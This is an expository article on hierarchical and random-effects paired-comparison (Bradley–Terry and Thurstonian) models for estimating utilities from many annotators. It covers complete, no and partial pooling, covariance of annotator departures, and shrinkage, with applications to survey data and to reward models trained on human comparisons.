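# Hierarchical and random-effects paired-comparison models for estimating utilities from many annotators

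## Paired comparisons, utilities and the problem of many annotators

Hierarchical, or random-effects, paired-comparison models estimate how much a population values a set of items when many people have each compared a few pairs. A paired comparison is a choice between two items, such as two chatbot answers or two universities. The people who choose are the annotators, and the number that represents how much someone values an item is its utility. Cattelan's review *Models for paired comparison data* includes applications to orange soft drinks, facial attractiveness and the risks of aircraft wiring. More recently, AI companies have used paired comparisons to train language models.

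### Why people compare instead of scoring

The obvious alternative to paired comparisons is to ask each person for a score, say from 0 to 100. Scores can do worse than comparisons, even though they look like richer data. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, point out that one such score can take about a hundred values while one comparison gives a single bit, and that scores can be turned into comparisons by sorting them.

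Annotators use rating scales differently. Some are generous, some are harsh, and some drift during a session. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), which studies ratings rather than comparisons, describes annotators who compress the 0–100 scale, stretch it or start from a different baseline. Comparisons avoid most of these differences, since a harsh annotator is harsh to both items.

Shah and colleagues checked whether the difference matters in practice. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 people in each. They randomly gave each person either a scoring or a comparison version of the same questions. They then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors in both.

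| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
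| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and less noisy on every task, but the large gaps in error were on questions with a right answer, like distances. The tasks closest to preferences, taglines and search results, have no right answer, so "error" there means how often people disagreed with each other. The gaps on those two tasks were only two and five percentage points.

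Lower noise alone doesn't make comparisons the better method either, because each one still carries only one bit. In their theoretical analysis, Shah and colleagues find that the estimation error shrinks at the same rate for both methods as judgments accumulate, so comparisons give more accurate estimates only if the noise in each one is low enough. They suggest measuring that noise on a few questions with known answers, but questions about preferences have none. For preferences, then, the main reasons to use comparisons are speed, ease and the absence of a personal scale.

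### The Bradley–Terry model

Write u_A and u_B for the utilities of two items. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that an annotator chooses A over B:

P(A over B) = exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the utility difference. Equal utilities give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Solving for the difference gives

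ln(p / (1 − p)) = u_A − u_B

where p is the probability of choosing A. The left side is the log-odds of p, and it is the scale on which Bradley–Terry utility differences live.

Researchers asked 303 students in Vienna to compare universities in six foreign cities, two at a time, and say which they would rather attend for a semester. Cattelan reports that 186 students chose London over Paris, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. If each undecided student counts as half a choice for each city, London's share is 199 out of 303, or 0.657. London's utility therefore exceeds that of Paris by the log-odds, ln(199/104) = 0.65.

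The model also implies that utility differences add up. With undecided students split in the same way, Paris beat Stockholm by 218 to 85, a difference of 0.94. London should therefore exceed Stockholm by 0.65 + 0.94 = 1.59, which corresponds to a share of 83% for London. The actual share was 86%, so the prediction was fairly close even though it didn't use the London–Stockholm answers.

With six cities and fifteen pairs, the fifteen log-odds won't add up exactly, so some compromise is necessary. The usual one is maximum likelihood: choose the utilities under which the observed choices were most probable. If c_ij is the number of times annotators chose item i over item j, the likelihood and its logarithm are

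L = ∏ P(i over j)^(c_ij)

ln L = Σ c_ij · ln P(i over j)

with the product and the sum running over all ordered pairs. Nothing in the formula records who made which choice. Multiplying the probabilities also treats every choice as independent of every other, given the utilities. The Vienna students gave 4,454 answers, but there were only 303 students, and a student who speaks good French may lean towards Paris in all five comparisons that include it. Cattelan considers it more realistic to treat one person's comparisons as dependent.

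The likelihood depends only on differences between utilities. Adding 5 to every utility changes none of the probabilities, so no amount of comparison data can determine the utilities' absolute levels. To get definite numbers, analysts either fix one item's utility at zero or require all the utilities to sum to zero. In a closely related model of preferences among six universities, Cattelan fixes Stockholm at zero, which puts London at 0.98. The sum constraint would put London at 0.58 and Stockholm at −0.41, but the difference would still be 0.98, up to rounding. A utility of zero therefore doesn't mean that an item is worthless, and a positive one doesn't mean that anybody likes it.

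Thurstone proposed that related model, the older of the two, in 1927 to study how people tell sensations apart. Each item produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression. The model therefore uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Zermelo wrote down the logistic version in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount this history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* and note that the two models usually fit data about equally well. Their units differ, so London's lead over Paris is 0.42 on Thurstone's scale and 0.65 in log-odds, but both correspond to a probability of 0.66.

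### Many annotators, few comparisons each

In the Vienna study, nearly everyone answered nearly every question. Modern collections of comparisons between chatbot responses are quite different. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tabulates three of them. PRISM has 1,500 annotators, with a median of 19 comparisons each. Community Alignment, the paper's own dataset, has 3,603 annotators from five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons each. HH, an earlier collection on helpfulness and harmlessness, has 169,352 comparisons from just 115 annotators, and its published form doesn't show which choices came from the same annotator.

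Even 67 comparisons provide less information than one might expect, because they are mostly about different things. An annotator in PRISM typically holds a handful of conversations and chooses among responses within them, and each prompt has a single annotator. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators on 2,582 of its prompts, which allows some direct checks of who disagrees with whom, but each annotator judged the prompt only once.

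Annotators also do very uneven amounts of work. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Smaller projects can be even more uneven. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. For *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions using a web browser, 5 of 56 contractors provided around half of the data.

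Subgroups vary in size too. Raj counts 75 countries among the 1,391 PRISM participants with complete demographic records, an average of fewer than 19 people per country, and many countries must have only a few.

### Pooling everyone, or no one

One way to handle such data, called complete pooling, is to ignore which annotator gave each answer and fit a single set of utilities to all the comparisons. The estimates are stable because they use every answer, but it can be unclear whose preferences they describe.

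Suppose ten annotators compare A with B repeatedly, each making the same number of comparisons. Six choose A 90% of the time, and the other four choose B 90% of the time. Each annotator has a strong preference, with a utility difference of either 2.2 or −2.2. Pooling their choices gives A a 58% share and a utility difference of 0.32, the same estimate that would result if all ten had a mild preference for A and chose it 58% of the time.

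Now suppose the six who favour A make 10 comparisons each while the four who favour B make 50 each. A wins 74 of 260 comparisons, and the pooled difference becomes −0.92. The sign has changed even though every annotator's preferences are the same and most still favour A. Complete pooling gives each comparison equal weight, so the most active annotators dominate. When 20 people supply 80% of the data, the fitted utilities mostly reflect their preferences, and a subgroup that supplies 3% of the comparisons has very little influence.

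Annotators' preferences seem to differ quite a lot, though the simplest measure, how often annotators disagree, overstates the difference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with several annotators on each, and classes about 39% of the pairs as ones where preferences diverge. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an OpenAI project with about 40 contractors, two annotators who judged the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time. But under the Bradley–Terry model, even people with identical utilities sometimes disagree, because their choices are partly random. An agreement rate of 72.6% would result if everyone chose the same favourite with probability 0.84, or if 84% of people firmly preferred one response and 16% firmly preferred the other. These two cases can't be told apart when each person judges each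 pair only once.

Repeated choices by the same people are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, asking each to choose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Some responses leaned traditional and some secular, and others differed in how much weight they put on security or on self-expression. In every country most people came out near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four corners. Grouping annotators by country would therefore leave much of the variation within each group. Preferences also vary among the students in the Vienna data. In Cattelan's fits, the chances of London, Paris and no preference are 61%, 28% and 11% for the students overall, but 46%, 41% and 13% for a management student with good English and French.

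Complete pooling is also the standard way to train a reward model, which is why the problem matters for AI. A reward model scores responses to prompts. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's final layer with a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it on human comparisons and adjust a chatbot so that its responses score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics involved, gives the usual training objective, which is to maximise the average of ln P(chosen response over rejected response). This is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with scores in place of utilities, and as with utilities, only differences between scores are identifiable. The objective has no term for who made the choice, so it assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Some newer reward models have annotator-specific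 parameters.

The opposite treatment is no pooling, which fits each annotator or subgroup from its own comparisons alone. This respects disagreement, but it asks too much of thin data. Take an annotator who would choose A over B 60% of the time, a true utility difference of 0.41. After ten comparisons there is about a one in six chance that this person has chosen B more often than A, and the estimate then has the wrong sign. (The survey of 15,000 people has a milder form of this problem. Only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the values in question, so some of the spread between people is presumably noise.)

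With only three comparisons, the estimated difference can be infinite. If the annotator chooses A twice and B once, the estimate is ln(2/1) = 0.69. If the annotator chooses A all three times, A's share is 1 and the log-odds are infinite. The likelihood then keeps rising as the difference grows, so it has no maximum. A difference of 2 gives three choices of A a probability of 0.68, a difference of 5 gives 0.98, and a difference of 10 gives 0.9999. An annotator who chooses A 60% of the time has a 28% chance of giving three identical answers, and so of getting an estimate of plus or minus infinity.

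The condition for finite estimates becomes harder to meet with more items. Hamilton and colleagues give Ford's form of the condition, which requires that for every division of the items into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first. A large pooled dataset may well meet this condition, but a single annotator's 19 comparisons, spread over different prompts, usually will not.

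Partial pooling lies between these two treatments. It estimates the utilities of each annotator or subgroup by combining their own data with the population's, weighting each by how informative it is. An annotator with three comparisons gets an estimate close to the population's, while one with three hundred gets an estimate close to what their own data alone would give. The annotator who chose A three times out of three gets a finite estimate, somewhat further towards A than the population average.

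There is some direct evidence that partial pooling helps, but it comes from ratings rather than comparisons. Raj used the scores of a shared reward model to predict held-out ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants. The typical error on the 0–100 scale was 25.5 points with a single conversion from score to rating, 23.7 with a separate conversion for each person, and 23.3 with partial pooling. Most of the gain came from letting the conversion differ between people. That might well change for comparisons, where each answer carries less information and separate fits are therefore less reliable.

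## Letting utilities differ between annotators

Partial pooling requires an estimate of how much annotators differ. The more they differ, the more likely one person's unusual choices are to reflect that person's tastes rather than noise. Hierarchical models treat annotators as draws from a population and estimate the population's average and spread from the comparisons.

### From population to annotator to choice

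Write u_ai for annotator a's utility for item i. The upper level of the model splits it into a population mean and a departure:

u_ai = μ_i + d_ai

Here μ_i is the average utility of item i across annotators, and d_ai is positive for annotators who value i more than average. The lower level is the Bradley–Terry model with the annotator's own utilities in it:

P(a chooses i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_ai − u_aj)))

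The random effects are each annotator's departures from the mean utilities, one for every item. In the model, an annotator's departures jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Suppose A has a mean utility of 1 and B a mean of 0, and an annotator's departures are −0.5 for A and 1.2 for B. This person's utilities are then 0.5 and 1.2, so they choose A only 33% of the time, although the average annotator prefers A. A person's departures stay the same across all their comparisons, and only the noise changes from one choice to the next.

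Böckenholt proposed this model in *Hierarchical modeling of paired comparison data* (2001). It extends Luce's 1959 model of a single individual's choices, which is the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options. Böckenholt also shows that standard multilevel software for binary data can fit the extended model.

For this to work well, the model has to add each person's departures to the utilities. Cattelan describes an earlier model, published by Lancaster and Quade in 1983, that instead let the probability of choosing one item over another vary between people separately for each pair. That makes a person's repeated judgments of London against Paris depend on each other, but leaves them unrelated to the same person's comparisons of London with Milan. A departure in London's utility affects all of that person's comparisons that include London.

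There is a Thurstonian counterpart. Each annotator has a set of impressions T_a, drawn from a normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and chooses i over j when

T_ai − T_aj + e_aij > 0

where e_aij is a separate normal error for each pair. Thurstone's 1927 model already allowed impressions of different items to be correlated, and Takane added the pair-specific errors in 1989. The practical difference from Böckenholt's model is that the noise in a single comparison is normal instead of logistic. Despite the method's age, researchers were slow to use it for studying people as well as items. Tsai and Böckenholt, in *Two-level linear paired comparison models*, remark that only recently had anyone noted that comparisons are useful for studying how individuals differ.

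### What the covariance matrix describes

The diagonal entries of Σ measure how much annotators differ about each item. The off-diagonal entries measure how these differences covary between pairs of items. A positive entry for A and C means that annotators who like A more than average also tend to like C more than average.

Choices depend only on differences, so the quantity that matters for a pair is the between-annotator variance of its utility difference:

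τ²_ij = Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij

If people who like A also like C, the last term is large and τ² for that pair is small. Annotators can disagree a great deal about how good A and C are and still mostly agree about which is better. (Comparisons can't determine every entry of Σ, a problem taken up later with model fitting.)

The matrix also explains why one person's comparisons are dependent. In an example with three items, the means are equal and each departure has a variance of 2. If the departures for A and C have a correlation of 0.8, and neither is correlated with B's, an annotator who chooses A over B has about a 67% chance of also choosing C over B. The chance would be 50% if the two choices were independent. With no correlation between any of the departures, it is still 59%, because both comparisons involve B and someone who rejected B probably likes it less than most people do. With a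 correlation of −0.8 between A and C, it falls to 52%.

Cattelan fitted the Thurstonian model to the Vienna data, which contain 303 students' answers on all 15 pairs of universities. Two of the pairs look alike if we count only the students who expressed a preference. The more popular university got 56% of their choices in one pair and 58% in the other.

| | Barcelona v. Milan | Paris v. St. Gallen |
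|---|---|---|
| Chose the first | 132 | 165 |
| No preference | 67 | 19 |
| Chose the second | 104 | 119 |
| Estimated correlation of impressions | 0.72 | −0.50 |
| Variance of the difference between them | 0.55 | 2.99 |

The fitted model treats the two pairs very differently. Students who liked Barcelona tended to like Milan, so most had no strong view about which was better, and this pair had more undecided answers than any other. Students who liked Paris tended to dislike St. Gallen, and the vote was fairly close because students with firm preferences were on opposite sides. Complete pooling would give both pairs a small utility difference.

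The data don't determine the correlations uniquely. Cattelan gives a second set that fits exactly as well, in which the two correlations are 0.69 and −0.69. But in both sets the variance of the difference is 5.4 times as large for Paris and St. Gallen as for Barcelona and Milan, so the contrast between the pairs doesn't depend on which set is used.

Allowing for dependence also lowers the apparent precision of the results, because fifteen answers from one student contain less information about the population than one answer from each of fifteen students. When Cattelan treated all the answers as independent, London's lead over Stockholm was about 22 times its standard error. In the model with correlated impressions, it was about 15 times. The ratio also fell for the other four universities.

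The model could still be improved. It assumes the same threshold for everybody, below which a difference counts as "no preference", but people may vary in how readily they call two options equal. Böckenholt (2001), in *Thresholds and Intransitivities in Pairwise Judgments*, developed a hierarchical model that allows "no preference" answers, and Cattelan reports that letting the threshold vary between people improved the fit.

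### Item features, annotator characteristics and classes

A full covariance matrix is practical for six universities, where it has 21 distinct entries. For 1,000 chatbot responses it would have about 500,000, and most responses would appear in only one or two comparisons, so the model needs some structure that links the items.

One option is to describe items by their features and let annotators differ in how much they care about each feature. If x_ik is the amount of feature k in item i, then

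u_ai = Σ_k b_ak x_ik

and each annotator's coefficients b_ak come from a common distribution. Economists call this a mixed logit, or random-coefficients, model. Suppose two responses differ only in that one is a unit briefer, and the coefficient on brevity has mean 0.2 and variance 1. An annotator one standard deviation above the mean chooses the brief response 77% of the time, and one a standard deviation below chooses it 31% of the time. Responses with similar features automatically have correlated utilities. With five features, the covariance matrix of the coefficients has 15 distinct entries however many responses there are, and the model can make predictions about responses that nobody has compared.

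*MixDPO* (2026), which applies mixed logit to training language models on comparisons, cites a result of McFadden and Train that mixed logit can, under mild conditions, approximate any random utility model (any model in which people choose the option with the highest noisy utility) as closely as desired. This result covers the family as a whole and doesn't guarantee that normally distributed coefficients on a handful of features will fit a particular dataset. *MixDPO* itself uses a much narrower version, with a single random multiplier on the strength of preference. A positive multiplier changes how firmly people hold a shared ranking but can't reverse it. The multiplier is also drawn anew for each decision, so the model doesn't connect the choices of one annotator.

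Known characteristics of the annotators can explain some of their departures. Böckenholt's model includes them:

u_ai = μ_i + Σ_p b_ip x_ap + d_ai

where x_ap is characteristic p of annotator a. The coefficient needs the subscript i, because a characteristic that raised all of someone's utilities equally would cancel out of every comparison. Age can't make a person choose "more"; it can only make them favour some items over others.

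Cattelan fitted a model with student characteristics to the Vienna data and found that knowing Italian, Spanish or French clearly raised the utility of the university where people speak that language. Knowing English had a much smaller effect on London's utility. By Cattelan's estimates, a student who has good English and isn't specialising in management chooses London over Paris 78% of the time if their French isn't good and 55% of the time if it is.

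Each annotator characteristic needs a coefficient for every item but one, so ten characteristics and six items require 50 coefficients. Casalicchio, Tutz and Schauberger (2015), in *Subject-specific Bradley–Terry–Luce models with implicit variable selection*, select variables as part of fitting the model. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis instead split annotators into subgroups wherever a characteristic makes a detectable difference to the utilities, and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each subgroup. This approach, which Cattelan also reviews, avoids assuming a formula for the effect of age, say, but it can overfit if the subgroups become too small. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, leave annotator effects out of most of their review because many of the statistical foundations for modelling them are still missing.

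The departure d_ai usually stays in the model because annotators with the same characteristics can still have different utilities, as when two French-speaking management students value Paris differently.

Latent classes replace the continuous distribution of departures with a few types of annotator. Class h contains a share π_h of the population, and everyone in it has the same utilities. The probability that a random annotator chooses i over j is then

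P(i over j) = Σ_h π_h · P_h(i over j)

where P_h is the Bradley–Terry probability with the utilities of class h. The ten annotators of the earlier example fit this exactly, as two classes with shares of 60% and 40%. Once someone has chosen A, the chance that they belong to the larger class rises from 60% to 93%, and the chance that they choose A again is 84%. Complete pooling would leave it at 58%.

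That inference is possible only if the data record which choices came from the same person. *MiCRo* (2025) trains reward models using a mixture of Bradley–Terry models and lets the class shares depend on the prompt. It assigns a class to each comparison rather than to each annotator, so it doesn't use the fact that someone who favours brevity in one comparison will probably favour it in others. Fang and colleagues also call mixtures in general notoriously difficult to analyse.

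Whether classes or a normal distribution will work better depends on how annotators' tastes are distributed. A normal distribution fitted to the ten annotators would have a mean difference of 0.44 and a variance of about 4.6. It would imply that A gets 57% of the choices, which is nearly right, but its "average annotator" would choose A 61% of the time, which is unlike anyone in the example. Classes work less well when tastes vary smoothly, because they divide a continuous range into arbitrary pieces. In the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, most people are near the middle, which looks more like a continuous spread than a few separate groups.

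### Hierarchical priors on items are a different model

Someone looking for software may find "hierarchical Bradley–Terry" models with no annotators in them. These put the common distribution on the items:

u_i ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Each item here has a single utility that all annotators share. The distribution describes how much items differ from each other, unlike Σ, which describes how much annotators disagree about them.

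Carpenter (2018), in *The Bradley-Terry Model of Ranking via Paired Comparisons*, gives a typical example in the statistical language Stan. It simulates 2,500 matches between 50 players and estimates both the players' abilities and the spread of those abilities. The true standard deviation is 1 and the estimate is 1.14, with a 90% interval from 0.95 to 1.36. As the estimated spread approaches zero, the players' abilities become equal. Carpenter also calls this limit complete pooling, but it pools across players, whereas complete pooling across annotators does not pull the items' utilities together.

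An item prior makes sense in sport. A tennis match has no judge whose tastes could vary, and the prior keeps an unbeaten player's estimated ability from being infinite. Firth's item random effects, which Cattelan discusses for contests between animals, serve a related purpose by accounting for unmeasured strengths that affect all of an animal's contests.

An item prior doesn't address disagreement between people. Applied to the same ten annotators, it would produce one small utility difference for all of them, slightly closer to zero than the one from complete pooling. Some software offers both kinds of prior, and they can be used together. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, give every item a normal prior in their basic model, with a spread that the user chooses, and provide Böckenholt's annotator departures as an extension. *Moving Beyond Medical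 Exams* (2025), a dataset of questions about mental healthcare with annotations from clinicians, uses a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model with annotator-specific parameters. These let the model use a clinician's answers across many questions, so it is less likely to overfit any one of them. The quickest way to tell which model a program fits is to check whether its data include a column for who made each choice.

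### Why pooled utilities are too flat

When annotators differ, complete pooling underestimates the average utility difference, and more data won't fix it.

Suppose A's utility exceeds B's by 1 on average, and the between-annotator variance τ² of that difference is 4, so its standard deviation is 2. An annotator exactly at the average chooses A 73% of the time. One standard deviation above the average, the difference is 3 and the annotator chooses A 95% of the time. One standard deviation below, the difference is −1 and the annotator chooses A 27% of the time. The same change in utility adds 22 percentage points in one direction and removes 46 in the other because the logistic curve flattens near 100%. Averaged over the population, A gets about 66% of the choices.

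A standard approximation gives the same answer on the log-odds scale:

pooled log-odds ≈ (mean utility difference) / √(1 + 0.346 · τ²)

Here that is 1/√(1 + 0.346 · 4) = 0.65, which corresponds to 66%. The formula comes from medical statistics, where patients in one village or clinic resemble each other much as one annotator's choices do. *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* uses it to convert effects within a survey area into effects across the population, and credits it to Zeger and colleagues. The direction of the change doesn't depend on the approximation, because the population-averaged effect is smaller in magnitude whenever clusters differ at all (*Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design*).

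The table keeps the mean difference at 1 and changes only how much annotators vary.

| Between-annotator variance τ² | Average annotator's own chance of choosing A | Share of annotators who prefer A | Population's choice share for A | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 100% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 84% | 70% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 73% | 69% | 66% | 0.65 |
| 9 | 73% | 63% | 62% | 0.49 |
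| 16 | 73% | 60% | 60% | 0.39 |

The same flattening occurs in reward models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled win probability as the average of the annotators' individual probabilities and fits the reward model to that average. If τ² is 4, a perfectly trained reward model would therefore learn a utility difference of 0.65 when the average annotator's difference is 1.

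Pooling can change the ranking when annotators vary more about some pairs than about others, and the Vienna students varied far more about some pairs. If τ² were the same for every pair, pooling would shrink all the differences by the same factor and leave the ranking roughly intact. Suppose everyone gives B a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, while A's utility has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 9. A has the highest average utility and narrowly beats B, with 52% of the choices. Against C, A gets 64% and B gets 73%. Across both opponents, A wins an average of 58% of the time and B wins 60%, so a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes the general result that, with unlimited data, the pooled fit converges to a ranking by Borda's rule, which scores each item by its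 average share of wins. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility.

The flattening in the Vienna data appears severe. Cattelan's model with correlated impressions implies that 61% of students choose London over Paris, 10% have no preference and 29% choose Paris, which is close to the actual vote. For a student whose utilities are exactly average, the same estimates imply probabilities of 82%, 15% and 3%. These second figures are less certain because each student judged London against Paris only once, so students' consistency has to be estimated from how well their fifteen answers fit together.

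Both sets are correct, but they have different uses. The Vienna study began with the practical problem that some partner universities attract more students than others. Someone planning the number of places needs the population's choice share, which is also the best forecast for a new student we know nothing about. The mean utilities describe a student with average tastes, and partial pooling pulls each student's own estimate towards them.

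## How partial pooling moves each annotator's estimate

For a single pair of items, partial pooling takes a weighted average of the annotator's own estimate and the population mean, and a short derivation gives the weights.

### The weight for one pair of items

For a single pair, A and B, let δ be one annotator's true utility difference, u_A − u_B. Across annotators, δ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², the between-annotator variance. This distribution is the prior, which describes what we know about an annotator before seeing any of their choices.

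Now the annotator chooses A in k of n comparisons. The log-likelihood is

ln L = k·δ − n·ln(1 + exp(δ))

It peaks where the probability of choosing A equals the observed share p = k/n, so the annotator's own estimate is y = ln(p/(1 − p)). The curvature at the peak is −n·p·(1 − p). The logarithm of a normal curve with variance V has curvature −1/V everywhere, so near its peak the likelihood resembles a normal curve centred on y with variance

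V ≈ 1 / (n·p·(1 − p))

This is the sampling variance. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution of δ in light of both. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

−(δ − μ)² / (2τ²) − (y − δ)² / (2V)

The peak is where the slope is zero, which requires (y − δ)/V = (δ − μ)/τ². Solving for δ gives the partially pooled estimate:

δ̂ = ω·y + (1 − ω)·μ, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

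The posterior is also normal, with variance ω·V, so its peak is also its mean.

Suppose the population mean is 0.2 and τ² is 0.5. An annotator chooses A in 8 of 10 comparisons, so y = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and V = 1/(10 · 0.8 · 0.2) = 0.625. The shrinkage weight ω is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.625) = 0.44, and the estimate is 0.44 · 1.39 + 0.56 · 0.2 = 0.73. This lowers the annotator's estimated chance of choosing A from 80% to 67%, compared with 55% for the average annotator. For another annotator who chooses A in 80 of 100 comparisons, y is again 1.39 but V is only 0.0625, so ω is 0.89 and the estimate falls only to 1.25, a 78% chance of choosing A.

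The first annotator's estimate is also less certain, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.53 compared with 0.24 for the second. There is still about an 8% chance that the first annotator actually prefers B.

When annotators have different numbers of comparisons, shrinkage can change their order. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, show this with estimates of toxoplasmosis rates in 36 cities in El Salvador, relative to what each city's age distribution would predict. The highest rate was 29% above expectation with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and shrinkage cut it to 3.5%. The second-highest was 21% above expectation with a standard error of 4 points, and it fell only to 19%.

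### Where the normal approximation fails

The formula for V uses the annotator's own share of choices, so it works badly when that share is close to 0 or 1. An annotator who always chooses A has p(1 − p) = 0, so V is infinite, ω is zero and the pooled estimate equals the population mean, as if the annotator had made no comparisons.

The exact posterior avoids this, because it combines the prior with the actual likelihood instead of a normal curve. Its mode, or highest point, satisfies

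k − n·P(δ) = (δ − μ) / τ²

where P(δ) is the logistic function of δ. The left side is the pull of the annotator's choices and the right side is the pull of the prior. For someone who chose A in 3 of 3 comparisons, the pull of the choices is 3 · (1 − P(δ)), which stays positive but fades as δ grows. The prior's pull gets stronger, and with μ = 0.2 and τ² = 0.5 the two balance at δ = 0.70. The annotator whose own estimate was infinite gets a 67% chance of choosing A.

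With ten comparisons, the formula and the exact posterior compare as follows.

| Choices of A out of 10 | Own estimate | ω from the formula | Estimate from the formula | Exact posterior mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| 10 | infinite | 0 | 0.20 | 1.28 |

The approximation is good when choices are fairly even but useless when they are unanimous. For 80 out of 100, the exact mode is 1.26, almost the same as the formula's 1.25. In their study of baseball hits, which are also binary outcomes, Efron and Morris chose players with 45 attempts because they wanted between 30 and 50 for a satisfactory normal approximation. Many annotators have fewer comparisons than that. The exact posterior is also slightly lopsided, so its mean and mode differ, and software may report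 either. For 8 out of 10, the mean is 0.80.

For a single pair, one can also shrink the share of choices instead of the log-odds. *Optimal shrinkage estimation of mean parameters in family of distributions* (2016) covers this case. The amount of shrinkage depends on the number of observations, not their outcomes, so unanimous choices cause no difficulty. But shares don't add up across pairs as utility differences do, so this method is less useful when there are many items.

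The same paper warns that standard empirical-Bayes methods depend on the assumed shape of the prior. The effect can be large, as the earlier example of ten annotators shows, six with a utility difference of 2.2 and four with −2.2. Suppose a new annotator from the same population chooses A in two of three comparisons. A normal prior with the population's mean and variance gives an estimate of 0.63. A prior with the two correct classes gives a 93% chance that the annotator belongs to the 2.2 class, and a posterior mean of 1.9.

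### Learning about pairs an annotator never saw

An annotator's choices between A and B can also change their estimate for C against D. How far depends on the covariance between the two utility differences, which comes from the covariance matrix Σ of the departures. If the annotator has compared only A and B, the estimate for the other pair is

δ̂_CD = μ_CD + [Cov(δ_CD, δ_AB) / τ²_AB] · (δ̂_AB − μ_AB)

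The last factor is how far the annotator's estimate for A against B has moved from the population mean. The fraction is how much δ_CD tends to differ between annotators whose δ_AB differs by one unit.

Suppose A and C are brief responses and B and D are long ones. The utility differences A − B and C − D each have a variance of 0.5 across annotators, their covariance is 0.3, and the average annotator is indifferent between C and D. For the annotator who chose A in 8 of 10 comparisons, the estimate for A against B moved from 0.2 to 0.73. Their estimate for C against D therefore moves by (0.3/0.5) · 0.53 = 0.32, which raises their chance of choosing C from 50% to 58%. With a covariance of −0.3, the chance would fall to 42%, and with zero covariance it would stay at 50%.

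Comparisons of one pair give limited information about another. The ten comparisons of A and B reduce the variance of this annotator's C–D difference from 0.5 to 0.42. Even unlimited comparisons of A and B would reduce it only to 0.32, because the correlation between the A–B and C–D differences is 0.6 rather than 1.

When two pairs share an item, an annotator's choices on one pair move the estimate for the other, even if the annotator's departures from the population utilities are uncorrelated. Suppose the departures for A, B and C each have a variance of 0.25. An annotator who chooses A over B in 8 of 10 comparisons might like A more than most annotators do, or like B less. The model splits the 0.53 change in the estimated difference equally between the two items, raising A's estimated utility by 0.26 and lowering B's by 0.26. The estimate for C against B then rises by 0.26, though the annotator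 never saw C.

With many pairs, the same calculation in matrix form is

û = μ + ΣXᵀ(XΣXᵀ + V)⁻¹(y − Xμ)

Here û and μ each list one utility per item, and y lists the annotator's own estimates for the pairs they compared. X has a row for each of those pairs, with 1 for the first item, −1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. V is now a diagonal matrix of sampling variances. With a single pair, this reduces to the weight ω.

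This kind of borrowing is necessary for data on chatbot responses because an annotator rarely sees the same pair twice. The earlier coefficient on brevity has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1 across annotators. Suppose one annotator chooses the briefer response in 14 of 19 comparisons, each on a different prompt. If the two responses always differ by one unit of brevity and nothing else that matters, V is 0.27 and ω is 0.79. The annotator's estimated coefficient is then 0.85, which implies a 70% chance of choosing the briefer response on a twentieth prompt.

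Borrowing depends on having the right covariances. A model with one brevity coefficient will apply an annotator's preference for brief answers on cooking questions to medical questions too, even if the two preferences are barely related. When two quantities are nearly uncorrelated, there is little to borrow. Raj, working with ratings, estimated two quantities for each annotator, found a correlation of only 0.09 between them, and shrank each one separately.

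### Estimating how much annotators differ

So far τ² has been known, but in practice it has to come from the data. Annotators' own estimates vary for two reasons: their true utility differences vary, and each estimate has sampling noise. The variance of the estimates is therefore about τ² + V, and subtracting the noise leaves an estimate of τ²:

τ̂² = max(0, variance of the annotators' own estimates − average V)

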